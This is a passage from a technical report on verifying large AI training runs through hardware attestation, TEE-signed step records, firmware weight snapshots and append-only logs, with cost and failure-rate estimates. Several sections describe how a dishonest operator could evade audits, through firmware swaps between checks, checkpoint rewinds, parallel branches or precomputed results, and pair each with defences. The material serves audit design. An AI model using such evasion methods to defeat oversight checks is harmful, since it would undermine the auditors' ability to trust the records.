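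The system runs each task (training, adding privacy noise, averaging the updates, and producing the new model) in its own confidential virtual machine. When a task finishes, software in the virtual machine hashes the inputs and outputs. Security hardware then signs those hashes together with a measurement of the task's code. Because the signature covers the program that supplied the hashes, an auditor who has read its code can conclude that the declared task turned these inputs into these outputs. Passing a record's hash to a GPU as a nonce is similar, but the GPU's evidence contains no measurement of the program that supplied the nonce.

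Guo and colleagues call such an environment an exclave. Outsiders can read all of its memory, which holds no secret keys, but they can't change what happens inside it. A virtual machine on current AMD processors, however, holds a secret that it uses to communicate with the chip's security processor, and AMD would have to release new firmware to remove it. Guo and colleagues therefore emulated the signer with a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip, and they acknowledge that this is slightly less secure.

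To audit a run, software builds a graph from the records, linking two records wherever an output hash in one equals an input hash in the other. If someone altered an update in transit, a link is missing. Skipping a privacy filter changes the graph's shape, and modified code produces a measurement that isn't on the auditor's list.

The tests were small. They used four clients with at most one H100 each, and the largest model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

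| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss of training speed, DistilGPT2 | 6% |
| Loss of training speed, GPT-2 | Under 10% |
| Loss of training speed, a five-layer image model | 11% |
| Creating and signing one attestation | 4 milliseconds |
| Hashing 1 gigabyte on a CPU | 687 milliseconds |
| Auditing 100 clients over 1,000 rounds | 19 seconds, 162 megabytes |

The audit test used synthetic records on a machine with four virtual processors. If each of the example cluster's 18,432 compute trays signed every step, and the time and space needed grew in proportion to the number of records, the same machine would need about eleven days and 7.7 terabytes to audit the whole run. An auditor could easily divide the work among more machines.

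For a suspicious auditor, the limits of what a record proves are a bigger problem than its overhead. As Guo and colleagues define it, a record proves only that the code produced a given output from a given input at least once, so a data owner could run the training task five times with different random seeds and submit the result it preferred. The records also contain no separate evidence from the GPU that computed the gradients.

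### Weight snapshots on the chip

Firmware on the accelerator is closer to the arithmetic than any program on the CPU. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having that firmware record the weights from time to time. The proposal is for governments that want to check companies, or each other, for large training runs that break agreed rules. At random moments, the firmware would do the following:

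1. Interrupt the chip and freeze it briefly.
2. Copy the region of memory that holds the weights to the host CPU, which saves it in the operator's own storage.
3. Hash the copy.
4. Keep the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write. Alternatively, sign it, send it to a server the auditor trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before the chip resumes work.

Chips have to hash the weights at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. The operator also keeps a transcript of the run, which includes its settings, the training data in order and intermediate checkpoints. If an inspector later finds a hash on a chip, the operator has to produce weights that match it and a transcript that shows how training produced them. A chain of step records with stored checkpoints could serve as this transcript.

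Shavit's scheme supplements remote reports with physical inspections. An operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, though probably not without damage that an inspector could see. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral facility. They confirm each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering.

The number of chips to inspect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the operator owns $C$ chips, each capable of $a$ operations per day, and the rules apply to runs of more than $H$ operations. A run that lasts $T$ days needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability $H/(aTC)$. If a chip saves $f$ snapshots per day on average, it saves at least one in a monitoring period of $T_m$ days with probability $1 - e^{-fT_m}$. The product of these two probabilities is the chance $q$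 that one inspected chip gives the run away. All $s$ inspections fail with probability $(1-q)^s$. To catch the run with probability $p$, the inspectors need

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

chips in each monitoring period. The factor $T_m/T$ accounts for a long run passing through several periods. The guarantee covers only runs of at least $2H$, because a snapshot from the first $H$ operations shows a model that was still within the limit.

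Shavit calculates how many inspections are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a training run, assuming H100s that save one snapshot every ten days on average. For an owner of 100,000 chips, detecting a run the size of GPT-3 (about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations) would take 24,300 inspections a year. A run of $10^{25}$ operations would take 771, and one of $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ would take 60. Larger runs need fewer inspections because they involve more chips.

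By the same formula, if the operator of the example cluster used 1% of its GPUs for an undeclared 30-day run, inspectors would have to examine 242 of the 73,728 GPUs that month. However, the snapshots would interrupt the main run. At Shavit's example rate, the cluster's GPUs would together save about 1.7 snapshots per 20-second step. If each snapshot froze the whole cluster for one second, training would take about 8.5% longer. Shavit recommends the lowest rate that still allows reliable detection, and an auditor who already knew that every GPU took part in the main run could set it much lower.

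This scheme remains a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 already has the fused key, secure boot and remote attestation it requires. The additional firmware would have to locate the weights, whose place in memory depends on the training program. It would also have to distinguish training from other heavy workloads such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to do that. The manufacturer would then have to stop signing firmware that lacked the logging feature.

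| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Cost per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record's hash as a nonce | The GPU's attestation key, plus the operator's word that the GPU did the work | One hardware signature per GPU, or one per 180 steps with hourly batches | The GPU may have had no part in the step |
| Signing key in a TEE | The measured program, the TEE's isolation and the secrecy of the key | One software signature per signer, plus hashing | The program doesn't observe the GPU's arithmetic |
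| Weight snapshots by firmware | The firmware and whoever signs it, backed by physical inspection | About 1.7 short freezes across the example cluster | The chip records nothing between snapshots, and the weights alone don't show which data produced them |

### A protocol for a whole run

A TEE can sign a record of every training step with little overhead, and hardware evidence collected at regular intervals can limit the damage if someone steals the signing key. The protocol below combines the two methods. The combination is this report's own, built from published parts, and no public source describes anyone running the whole sequence.

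The Grace CPUs in the example cluster's GB200 trays can't run confidential virtual machines, so the protocol instead assumes trays that can, as NVIDIA claims Vera Rubin trays can. An attestation period lasts one hour, or 180 steps, so there are 1,440 periods in 60 days.

1. **Run manifest.** Before training starts, the operator writes a document that fixes the run's identifier, code, settings, dataset, planned number of steps, rule for ordering the data and seed for the initial weights. It publishes a salted hash of this document, $M$.
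2. **Roster.** The operator and auditor agree on the list of devices, with the certificate, serial number and place of each. The root of the list's Merkle tree is $R$.
3. **Start of an attestation period.** The auditor issues a fresh challenge, $c$. Every device returns evidence with the nonce $n = \text{SHA-256}(c \,\|\, M \,\|\, R \,\|\, r)$, where $r$ is the hash of the latest step record, or of an opening entry if training hasn't begun. The TEE on each compute tray also creates a new signing key and includes the public half in its evidence. A verifier checks everything, and the root of the accepted evidence goes into the next step record.
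4. **Signed steps.** After each step, every compute tray signs the hash of its weights together with the step number and the hash of the previous record. A coordinating TEE checks these signatures, combines the hashes and signs the step record.
5. **Close of the period.** The auditor issues another challenge and the devices attest again, with the period's last record in the nonce. If the roster hasn't changed, this round also opens the next period. The trays erase their old keys and create new ones.
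6. **Publication.** The operator builds a Merkle tree from the 180 step records, signs its root and submits it to a public log.

The manifest builds on two of Shavit's suggestions. An operator that commits to the settings and data before training doesn't know what a snapshot will contain, so it can't invent a transcript to fit one. Generating the initial weights from a short seed by a known method stops the operator from presenting one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" with the previous run's result. Shavit notes that committing in advance is harder in online reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates the training data.

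Each hourly round closes one period and opens the next, so the run needs 1,441 rounds. In each round, the auditor can send every GPU the same challenge. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from July, defines a message that a central service sends to many devices at once. Each device can use the message as a nonce, and it may contain a timestamp in a standard format.

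In the RATS architecture, Birkholz and colleagues warn that if an attacker delays this kind of shared marker on its way to the verifier, the verifier may accept evidence from a past period as fresh. The operator controls the network inside the data centre and could easily delay messages there. The auditor should therefore issue the markers itself and use its own clock to time how long the evidence takes to come back.

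### Step 100,000

Without stoppages, step 100,000 ends 23 days, 3 hours and 33 minutes into the run. It belongs to period 556, which covers steps 99,901 to 100,080.

When that period starts, all the devices sign a nonce that includes the hash of record 99,900, and the trays create new keys. Step 100,000 begins with the weights whose hash closed record 99,999. The manifest's ordering rule determines the batch. After the GPUs compute and apply the update, each of the 18,432 compute trays hashes its share of the new weights and signs the result. At 96 bytes each, the signatures take up 1.8 megabytes per step, or 459 gigabytes if the operator keeps them for the whole run. The coordinating TEE combines the hashes into the weight tree described earlier and signs the step record. When the hour ends, the devices sign a nonce that covers record 100,080, which also fixes record 100,000 through the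 chain of hashes.

Suppose that months later an auditor picks this step and one tray, tray 7 in rack 412. The operator has to hand over:

- the tray's signed hash, with 15 further hashes that connect it to the weight root in the step record;
- the step record, with 8 hashes that connect it to the period's root;
- the log's receipt for that root;
- the tray's evidence from the start and the close of the period.

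If everything matches, a tray with approved firmware was on the roster at the start and end of the hour, and a measured program running on it signed for these weights. The match doesn't establish that the GPUs carried out the declared calculation in between. That would require a certificate about the workload or a replay of the step.

### Changes between two attestations

Almost an hour passes between each tray's two rounds of evidence. In that time, an operator could pass the opening check, load altered firmware, interfere with training, restore the approved version and pass the closing check.

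In this protocol, any change that requires a restart should leave traces. The tray's signing key exists only in the TEE's memory, so a restart destroys it and the tray can't sign the remaining steps of the period. The GPU's encrypted sessions with its neighbours end too. A TPM's quote contains a count of resets, which the auditor can compare between the two rounds. To help this along, the rules can say that any restart ends the period for that tray. (In a cluster of this size, honest failures will also end periods early.)

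Surprise challenges raise the risk for an operator who cheats repeatedly. If a tray runs altered firmware for ten minutes of an hour, one challenge at a random moment in that hour has a one-in-six chance of catching it. A single ten-minute intrusion will therefore escape five times out of six, but if the operator does this every hour for a day, with one challenge each hour, the chance of escaping all 24 challenges is about 1.3%. The deadline for an answer must be shorter than the time needed to restore the approved firmware.

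An attack on firmware that is already running is harder to detect. Loading different firmware would change the GPU's attestation key, as Gu and colleagues explain, but an attacker who exploits a bug in memory changes neither the key nor the measurements, so the closing evidence shows no sign of the attack. Shorter periods don't help, so the auditor needs a check on the results, such as a replay.

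### Rewinding to an old checkpoint

When a TEE restarts, it loses the contents of its memory and has to load its state from storage that the operator controls. The operator could supply an old checkpoint with a genuine signature. The program would continue from there, and its history would omit the training done after that checkpoint.

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual defence, a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can raise but never lower. Each time the program saves its state, it raises the counter and signs the new value together with a hash of the state. After a restart, it accepts only a state whose signed value matches the counter. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV have no such counter, so the operator has to add a TPM, a separate security module or an outside counter service.

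How often the program raises the counter determines how much history the operator can erase. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, groups changes into epochs and registers each epoch with a trusted counter. A crash can lose at most one epoch if the program waits for confirmation before continuing, and up to two if it doesn't wait. Steps in the example run take 20 seconds, so with hourly epochs an operator could erase 180 or 360 of them. A counter could easily keep up with one update every 20 seconds, so the program could raise it at each step, and the operator could then erase only one or two steps.

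A strict counter would also forbid the rewinds that developers need when training becomes unstable. Burke and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for software releases, where administrators sometimes need to restore an older version. Their system, REBOUND, checks each rollback against a policy, writes it to a tamper-evident log and includes it in the next signed state. In tests on release pipelines, it added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the build time of complex ones. Nobody has reported using it for training, but the same rule would work there. The program could load an old checkpoint if the next entry declared it, and the counter would keep rising.

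They also describe a subtler attack. An administrator who wants to restore an old version asks the storage system which versions are available. An attacker can return an outdated list, which still has a genuine signature, and so lead the administrator to restore a version that has since been withdrawn. Including the current list in the newest signed state prevents this. In a training run, the latest step record would have to commit to the set of checkpoints from which the operator may still resume.

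### Two histories in parallel

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) studies SGX, an Intel technology that runs individual programs in TEEs. It warns that an attacker can run two copies of a program even if the program uses a monotonic counter, and that a comprehensive defence needs a trusted third party, either central or distributed.

The operator could copy a checkpoint at hour 300 of a training run and continue training from it twice, once with the declared data and once with undeclared text added. Both branches would have valid signatures and consecutive step numbers. The operator could then show the auditor the clean branch and deploy the model from the other, or show different branches to a regulator and a customer.

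A public append-only log can act as the third party. It stores its entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root as the tree grows. For each new entry it issues a receipt proving that the entry is in the tree. Even with a billion entries, a receipt needs only about 30 hashes. A similarly short proof can show that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published on its standards track in March, gives a general design for logs of signed statements.

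To limit parallel branches, the log accepts only one entry per run per period, and the coordinating TEE starts a new period only after it receives the receipt for the previous one. A second branch would have to stop after an hour or register as a separate run, which everyone could see. The machines on the roster also can't do twice the work, so a second branch would slow the first or need other hardware.

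The company that runs the log might collude with the operator and show each auditor a different tree. Auditors can detect this by comparing their signed roots, because a correctly run log has only one root for each tree size. In a dispute between states, each side could run its own log and require receipts from both. But the log can't reveal a branch of the run that the operator trains on unlisted machines without signatures. To catch that, the auditor would have to compare the deployed model's weights with the final step record.

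### Dating a record from both sides

A signature alone doesn't reliably show when it was made. An operator accused of breaking a rule in March could write a convincing record in June, with March timestamps, and sign it on genuine hardware.

The auditor's challenge sets the earliest possible date for any record that depends on it, because nobody could have predicted the challenge. Liu and Sharma use one nonce throughout a run, which on its own shows only that the record began after the verifier issued the nonce. In the hourly protocol, each period's first record contains the root of evidence that depends on a new challenge, and all later records in the period depend on that first record. The log's receipt sets the latest possible date, because it shows that the root existed when the log accepted it.

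Suppose the auditor issues the challenge for period 556 at 12:00 and the log issues its receipt at 13:02. The operator must have written all 180 records within those 62 minutes. The steps take 60 minutes, which leaves two for collecting evidence and publishing.

Both dates are for when the records were written, and the computation could be older. An operator could secretly train the whole model on machines that are not on the roster, then feed the stored results to the declared cluster at a realistic pace, with a new challenge each hour. This won't work if the measured program on each tray really performs the updates, but an operator who had compromised that program could do it.

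The auditor can make this much harder by making the training depend on the challenge. The manifest would specify how each hour's challenge determines the order of that hour's text, about 18 billion tokens at 100 million per step. The weights after the first step would then depend on a number that didn't exist an hour earlier, and results computed in advance would fail a replay. The developer would have to accept a data order it couldn't choose or know beforehand, and its loading software would have to reshuffle the text every hour without delaying the GPUs.

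## Running attestation across a fleet

If every GPU in the example cluster attested at every step, the verifier would receive about 3,700 reports a second. The whole run would produce 19 billion reports, or 96 terabytes assuming 5 kilobytes each. Hourly attestation would produce 106 million reports, or about half a terabyte, which fits on one drive.

The 5-kilobyte figure is a guess, but the buffers in NVIDIA's management library set an upper limit. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport* lists a buffer of 8,192 bytes for a GPU's report and another of 4,096 bytes for an optional second report. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuCertificate* lists one of 5,120 bytes for the attestation certificates. If every GPU filled all three buffers every hour, the run would produce 1.8 terabytes.

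Other devices in the fleet can be attested along with the GPUs. An auditor collecting evidence from every device in the compute trays and all six signers in each switch tray would receive 294,912 signed statements per round, or four per GPU. At 5 kilobytes per statement, hourly rounds would produce about 2 terabytes of evidence in eight weeks.

Checking all this takes little computing power. Suppose a processor core needs one millisecond per signature, and each GPU requires three signature checks of its own, one for the report and two for certificates. Eleven cores could then keep up with all the GPUs even if they attested at every step. The time each device needs to sign and the outside services the verifier depends on are tighter limits.

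### Hosted and local verifiers

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes verification through the company's own cloud service as the safest arrangement. The service returns signed tokens, and customers need no verification infrastructure of their own. That suits a company that already trusts NVIDIA, but a foreign government couldn't reproduce the result without the raw evidence. NVIDIA could also see from the requests how many GPUs the run used and when they attested.

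With a local verifier, the operator or auditor runs the comparison on its own machines. The verifier still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation answers, as Intel's local verifier depends on Intel, but it can save copies of them.

Reference values are the easier of the two to save, because GPUs with the same firmware share them. A uniform fleet needs only one file for the driver and one for the VBIOS, whereas a verifier that downloaded both for every GPU would make 147,456 requests per round. A page on the IETF's wiki notes that NVIDIA's responses carry no caching instructions, so each client has to decide how long to keep a file. Each response includes the time of the last update. An auditor should record that time and keep the file, in case NVIDIA later replaces it.

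Revocation answers are harder to save because each GPU has its own identity certificate. By default, the verifier also sends a new nonce with each query, which a saved answer can't match. The documentation for NVIDIA's older Python tools, reproduced by the software-security site Socket, describes a setting that omits this nonce in local verification. If the verifier used that setting and kept each answer for a day, it would make about 4.4 million queries for identity certificates over the run instead of 106 million. However, a revocation could then take a day, or 4,320 training steps, to reach the verifier.

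NVIDIA reports the nonce match and the validity of the OCSP response as separate claims, so a policy can accept a saved response with a valid signature while rejecting one that can't be authenticated.

### Aggregation by rack

A collector in each rack could gather the rack's 288 statements and combine them in a Merkle tree. The auditor would receive 1,024 roots per round, about 49 kilobytes in all, and could then request the full evidence from randomly chosen racks.

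Sampling is useful mainly for secrecy, since the operator may not want to disclose every firmware version and serial number. It saves little bandwidth, because a complete round of GPU reports is only about 370 megabytes. If ten racks had bad evidence and the auditor opened 100 random racks each hour, it would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the ten in the first hour. The chance of missing all ten for a whole day would be negligible.

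The operator must publish the roots before it learns which racks the auditor has chosen. If the collector sends only a verdict and not the signed originals, the auditor has to attest the collector too, including its software and policy.

### When the verification service is down

*Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), an essay by a proponent of the technology, argues that the infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale. A training cluster has to run for weeks, so depending on an outside service for attestation is a weakness.

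An outage needn't stop the run, however. The devices can still sign the auditor's challenge, and the operator can publish the root of the evidence on time and submit the evidence for checking later, when the signatures will still be valid. Until the service returns, a GPU that should have failed the check may continue to contribute gradients. If so, the operator would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint or disclose the affected steps.

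An outage of the verification service is harder to wait out when machines must pass a check before they can start. NVIDIA describes a setup in which a broker called Trustee sends evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and releases secrets, such as the keys to encrypted software images, only if the evidence satisfies the operator's policy. Machines that already have their secrets can keep running during an outage, but replacements can't start. The operator could reduce this risk by attesting spare machines in advance or by running its own verifier as a backup.

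### How often machines fail

Machines need replacing often. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 H100 GPUs for 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's figure of one interruption every 2.78 hours, or about 466 over the run.

Meta has since published figures for larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one every 2.6 hours with eight GPUs per server. If both counts cover the same kinds of interruption, the rate per server had nearly halved since Llama 3. For 100,000 GPUs, however, the paper puts the interval at 18 minutes, which implies a rate per server almost three times that of the 32,000-GPU job.

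Scaled to the example cluster, these two rates give 21 to 59 interruptions a day, or about 1,270 to 3,540 over the run. GB200 racks may fail more or less often than Meta's servers. If failures were independent, 41% of hours would pass without an interruption at the lower rate and 9% at the higher. Because the attestation period assumes a fixed roster, interruptions would usually end it early for some part of the cluster.

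If every interruption required new evidence from all 73,728 GPUs, the run would need between 94 and 261 million reports on top of the scheduled 106 million. If only the four GPUs in the affected tray had to attest again, it would need about 5,000 to 14,000 extra reports. The operator should therefore record each roster change as a small update that lists the device that left, the device that joined, the step at which this happened and the new root of the roster.

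Not every interruption changes the set of machines in a training run. In 19 ByteDance jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs, Wan and colleagues resolved 33% of failures by removing a machine that real-time checks had identified, 23% by retrying, and 9% by returning to older code. But when a job hangs for no clear reason, ByteDance's system removes a whole group of machines that work together, so that training can resume before anyone finds the cause. In one case it removed six machines, only two of which turned out to be defective. The other four could rejoin later, and an auditor would see them leave and return with no sign of a fault in their attestation evidence.

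A machine can also pass every attestation and still compute wrong results, a problem called silent data corruption. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults of this general kind caused 37 interruptions, which Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven servers. Some investigations took days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. The operator therefore has to be free to remove such a machine even if it passes attestation.

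### Spares and code changes

ByteDance keeps a pool of warm standbys, which are spare machines in low-power sleep with the software already installed and a self-check passed. It models simultaneous failures with a binomial distribution and keeps enough standbys to cover the 99th percentile. To cover a full day of failures with the same probability, the operator of the example cluster would need about 33 spare trays at Meta's lower failure rate and 78 at the higher one.

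These spares belong on the roster from the beginning, marked separately from active trays. A sleeping tray can't answer a challenge, so the auditor would have to accept evidence from before it went to sleep and require new evidence when it wakes. A suspicious auditor will also want to know what the spares do in the meantime, because the 78 trays hold 312 GPUs, which could do a modest amount of undeclared work. The operator could let the auditor wake spares at random, but a prompt response wouldn't prove that a tray had been asleep.

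Developers also interrupt training on purpose. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes in three months on ByteDance's platform, 17% of all incidents. The system delays changes that aren't urgent until the next failure and applies them during the recovery. If no failure occurs, it applies them after 24 hours by default.

It can apply these changes without rebuilding the software environment on each machine. This saves time, but it would be a problem for the TEE-based protocol because the measurement in the processor's quote might describe the program as it was when the virtual machine started. A new training program could then run under the old measurement. To prevent this, a measured loader would have to hash each new version before running it and put the hash in the next step record. The auditor also needs the new code, or a commitment to it, since NVIDIA's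 reference values don't cover the operator's own software.

### How a replacement joins a running job

In ordinary synchronous training, all the GPUs stop when one fails. Salpekar and colleagues found that recovery took up to 10 minutes at about 100,000 GPUs, even after much work to shorten it. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster was training only 44% of the time.

Their alternative is to divide the cluster into replicas, each with its own full copy of the model. They settled on 10 to 20 replicas of several thousand GPUs each. If a GPU fails, only its replica goes offline, and the others keep training on their own shares of the data. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

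The returning replica has to catch up with a model that changes every 20 seconds. Suppose replicas 0, 1 and 2 are about to begin step 100 when replica 3 returns with its last state from step 96. Replica 3 copies the end-of-step-99 weights and optimizer state from the other replicas' machines while they compute step 100. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the combined gradient and applies the same update as the others, so all four replicas begin step 101 with identical weights.

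Attestation would fit into this procedure as follows:

1. The coordinating TEE records that replica 3 has stopped and removes the failed tray from the active roster.
2. A spare tray answers a new challenge, creates a signing key and sets up encrypted sessions with its neighbours.
3. The verifier checks the spare's evidence while the replica is still loading its software.
4. The replica copies the current weights and hashes them. The result must match the weights in the latest step record.
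5. The roster update goes into the record of the step in which the replica contributes zero. Its gradients count from the next step.

If the verifier is slow, the replica can contribute zeros for a few more steps, and the run loses only that replica's share of the work. The main drawback is that recovery reboots every GPU in the replica. With 16 replicas, each replica in the example cluster would have 4,608 GPUs, and all of them would need to attest again. Over the run, this would add between 6 and 16 million reports, still far fewer than the number of scheduled reports.

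Replicas also complicate the step record. A step with one replica missing uses less data than planned, so the record must list which replicas contributed. Meta's engineers wanted the run to train on each batch exactly once, so a failed replica later resumes from the point in its data where it stopped. The order of the data therefore depends on the failures, and an auditor can't work it out from the manifest alone. Meta's system already saves a file with every GPU's position in the data at each step, and the operator could add a hash of that file to the record.

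The program that admits a replica runs on the CPU, because the GPUs can't easily handle the logic. It would be a natural place to check the roster. At 100,000 GPUs, it initially took 9 seconds to agree on which replicas were healthy, and Meta reduced this to 0.7 seconds. A roster check that looked up an earlier verification result could probably fit into that time, but a call to an outside service might not.

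### Firmware updates and failed checks

During a 60-day run, a vendor may publish firmware that the operator needs to install. The operator could take one replica offline at a time to update it. With 16 replicas and an hour for each, the fleet would run a mixture of versions for 16 hours and lose computing equal to about one hour of the whole cluster. Updating each tray only when it fails for some other reason would be slower. With at most 59 interruptions a day, reaching all 18,432 trays would take at least 312 days.

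During the hours a staged update takes, the verifier has to accept both the old and new versions. The policy should name both and give the old one an expiry date, so that the operator can't keep running a vulnerable version indefinitely by claiming that the update is still in progress. A cluster with several generations of GPU needs a separate policy for each, and some GPUs may not support attestation. NVIDIA's current attestation tools have an error code for systems that contain an unsupported GPU.

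Reference values may arrive after the firmware they describe, leaving the verifier with a signed measurement and nothing to compare it with. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists missing files and network problems as two reasons a reference file can't be retrieved. The safest rule is to wait for the file before installing the firmware. If a security fix is too urgent to wait, the operator can install it, keep the evidence and have the verifier check it once the file arrives.

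A policy has to separate these cases from signs of tampering. One workable version would be:

| Finding | Ordinary explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer before the deadline | Crash, network fault or slow driver | Retry with a new nonce, then quarantine |
| No reference file | Late publication or a network fault | Continue, record an exception and check later |
| Older firmware version | Staged update | Continue until the old version expires |
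| Wrong measurement for the declared version | Repaired GPU with an old driver, or a faulty update | Quarantine and investigate |
| One device's certificate revoked | Compromised or withdrawn device | Quarantine permanently |
| Certificate for a whole GPU model revoked | Compromise of a shared key | Stop the run or agree on a fleet-wide exception |

A quarantined tray leaves the active roster, and its GPUs stop contributing gradients. Stopping the whole run after any failed check would be unworkable. If one report in 10,000 failed for a harmless reason, a round of 73,728 reports would average about seven failures and almost always have at least one. At that rate, even quarantine would remove up to 177 trays a day, several times as many as hardware faults do. These removals would stay below one a day only if fewer than one report in 1.8 million still failed for a harmless reason after retries.

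Operators will want to record exceptions, for example for devices whose reference file is missing, and a dishonest operator would try to hide altered machines among them. The auditor can limit this by capping the number of devices under exception and setting an end date for each exception. The auditor should also require that the raw evidence be kept. If a missing reference file arrives a week later and doesn't match, the auditor can then use that evidence to identify which trays were affected and at which training steps.

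### The cost of confidential mode in training

The TEE-based protocol depends on confidential mode, which encrypts traffic between devices and slows training. By how much depends mainly on the communication pattern.

Early estimates were discouraging. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied data parallelism, in which GPUs pass gradients around a ring and add them up as they go. With $n$ GPUs and $k$ exchanges per step, each step requires

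$4k(n-1)$

encryption or decryption operations per GPU. Training GPT-2-XL, which has 142 exchanges per step, on four GPUs thus takes 1,704 of them. Larger but fewer transfers greatly reduced the cost. NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so they wrote their own encryption code to imitate it. Their figures say little about hardware that encrypts the links itself.

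*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports measurements from a server with eight B200s, where each job ran with and without confidential mode. Its authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing low overhead.

| Communication pattern | Test | Step time relative to normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, default transfer size | Average of several models, 4 GPUs, emulated | 8.68 times |
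| Data parallelism, larger transfers | GPT-2-XL, 4 GPUs, emulated | 3.03 times |
| Sharded data parallelism | GPT-2-XL, 2 GPUs, emulated | 1.21 times |
| Tensor parallelism, 16-bit numbers | 41 billion parameters, 8 B200s | 1.13 times |
| Tensor parallelism, 8-bit numbers | 41 billion parameters, 8 B200s | 1.24 times |
| Expert parallelism | About 43 billion parameters, 8 B200s | 1.11 times |

All of the slowdown in confidential mode came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, and the arithmetic was not slowed. On four B200s, the speed of an all-reduce, the operation that adds up gradients, fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The paper reports this as a 10% loss, but its figures work out to 16%. The delay for a short message between GPUs rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, which hurts expert parallelism because GPUs send many small pieces of data to each other's experts. NVIDIA's claim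 of up to 98% of normal speed is for running finished models, so it doesn't contradict the larger losses in training.

If the same 11 to 13% applied to the example cluster, the run would take 67 or 68 days instead of 60. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* covers only a single server. Between servers, confidential mode still blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data has to go from one GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. The path between a CPU and its GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second in most of the paper's tests, because only one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU.

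The time spent copying data through the CPU depends heavily on the traffic between racks. As a rough estimate, if the 16 replicas of the example cluster exchanged gradients for a two-trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, each GPU would send and receive about 1.6 gigabytes per step. Copying this through the CPU in both directions would take a third of a second, less than 2% of a 20-second step. However, each replica spans 64 racks, which also exchange data among themselves. If this raised the traffic tenfold, copying would take 16% of the step unless the software could overlap it with computation. Nobody has published a measurement at this scale.

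An emerging standard called TDISP would let a GPU and a network card exchange data directly inside the protected boundary. In June 2026, the hardware and drivers for it were not yet available on the tested B200 system.

Confidential mode may also lengthen recoveries. The benchmark didn't measure how long attestation or starting a confidential virtual machine takes, and a cluster with dozens of interruptions a day would repeat these steps often. Confidential mode also makes faults harder to find because it disables GPU profiling and some timing functions that could leak information, though engineers can still trace activity on the host.

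### NVIDIA's fleet monitoring

An operator can avoid the encryption overhead by attesting its GPUs in normal mode. NVIDIA's current attestation software, which replaces its earlier Python tools, supports both normal and confidential modes. But in normal mode, the signed steps lose much of their protection against the host.

NVIDIA offers this kind of check through Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves. The service is now generally available and free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. According to NVIDIA, an open-source agent on each server collects data on power, temperature, errors and configuration and sends it to a cloud dashboard. The agent also requests signed evidence from the GPUs and submits it to NVIDIA's verification service, which returns a pass or fail. Checks run daily or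 on demand.

The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to a mirrored copy of NVIDIA's installation guide, attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential mode. An operator who followed the TEE-based protocol would therefore need separate tools for that protocol's evidence.

Fleet Intelligence would give the operator of the example cluster a useful inventory. Daily checks would produce 4.4 million GPU reports over the run and could reveal a tray with the wrong firmware before it caused problems. They would be less useful to an outside auditor, because 4,320 training steps would pass between checks. The announcement doesn't describe a way to supply the auditor's own nonce or the hash of a training record, and the operator decides which servers to enrol.

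The service can't enforce the roster either. NVIDIA says the software is read-only, has no kill switch and can't change how a GPU behaves, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Customers worried about interference from NVIDIA will welcome these limits, but they also mean that a failed check only produces an alert, and the operator has to remove the machine.

The agent collects its evidence through the host. NVIDIA is also extending its methods to out-of-band attestation, which goes through the management controller and is already possible on the GB200 switch tray. An auditor could combine frequent checks by the agent with occasional challenges through the controller, but the auditor itself would have to match the results to the roster.

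## What an attested record shows about the computation

We assume for now that nobody has extracted a key from the signing hardware and that every chip reports only what it measured. The operator of the example cluster hands over a complete record of the 60-day run, with valid evidence for every hour. That record supports some claims much better than others.

| Claim | What attestation does | Why |
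|---|---|---|
| These devices are genuine | Establishes it | Each signature leads back to a key that the manufacturer certified |
| They ran this firmware | Establishes it at startup, supports it afterwards | The chip measures firmware only when it loads |
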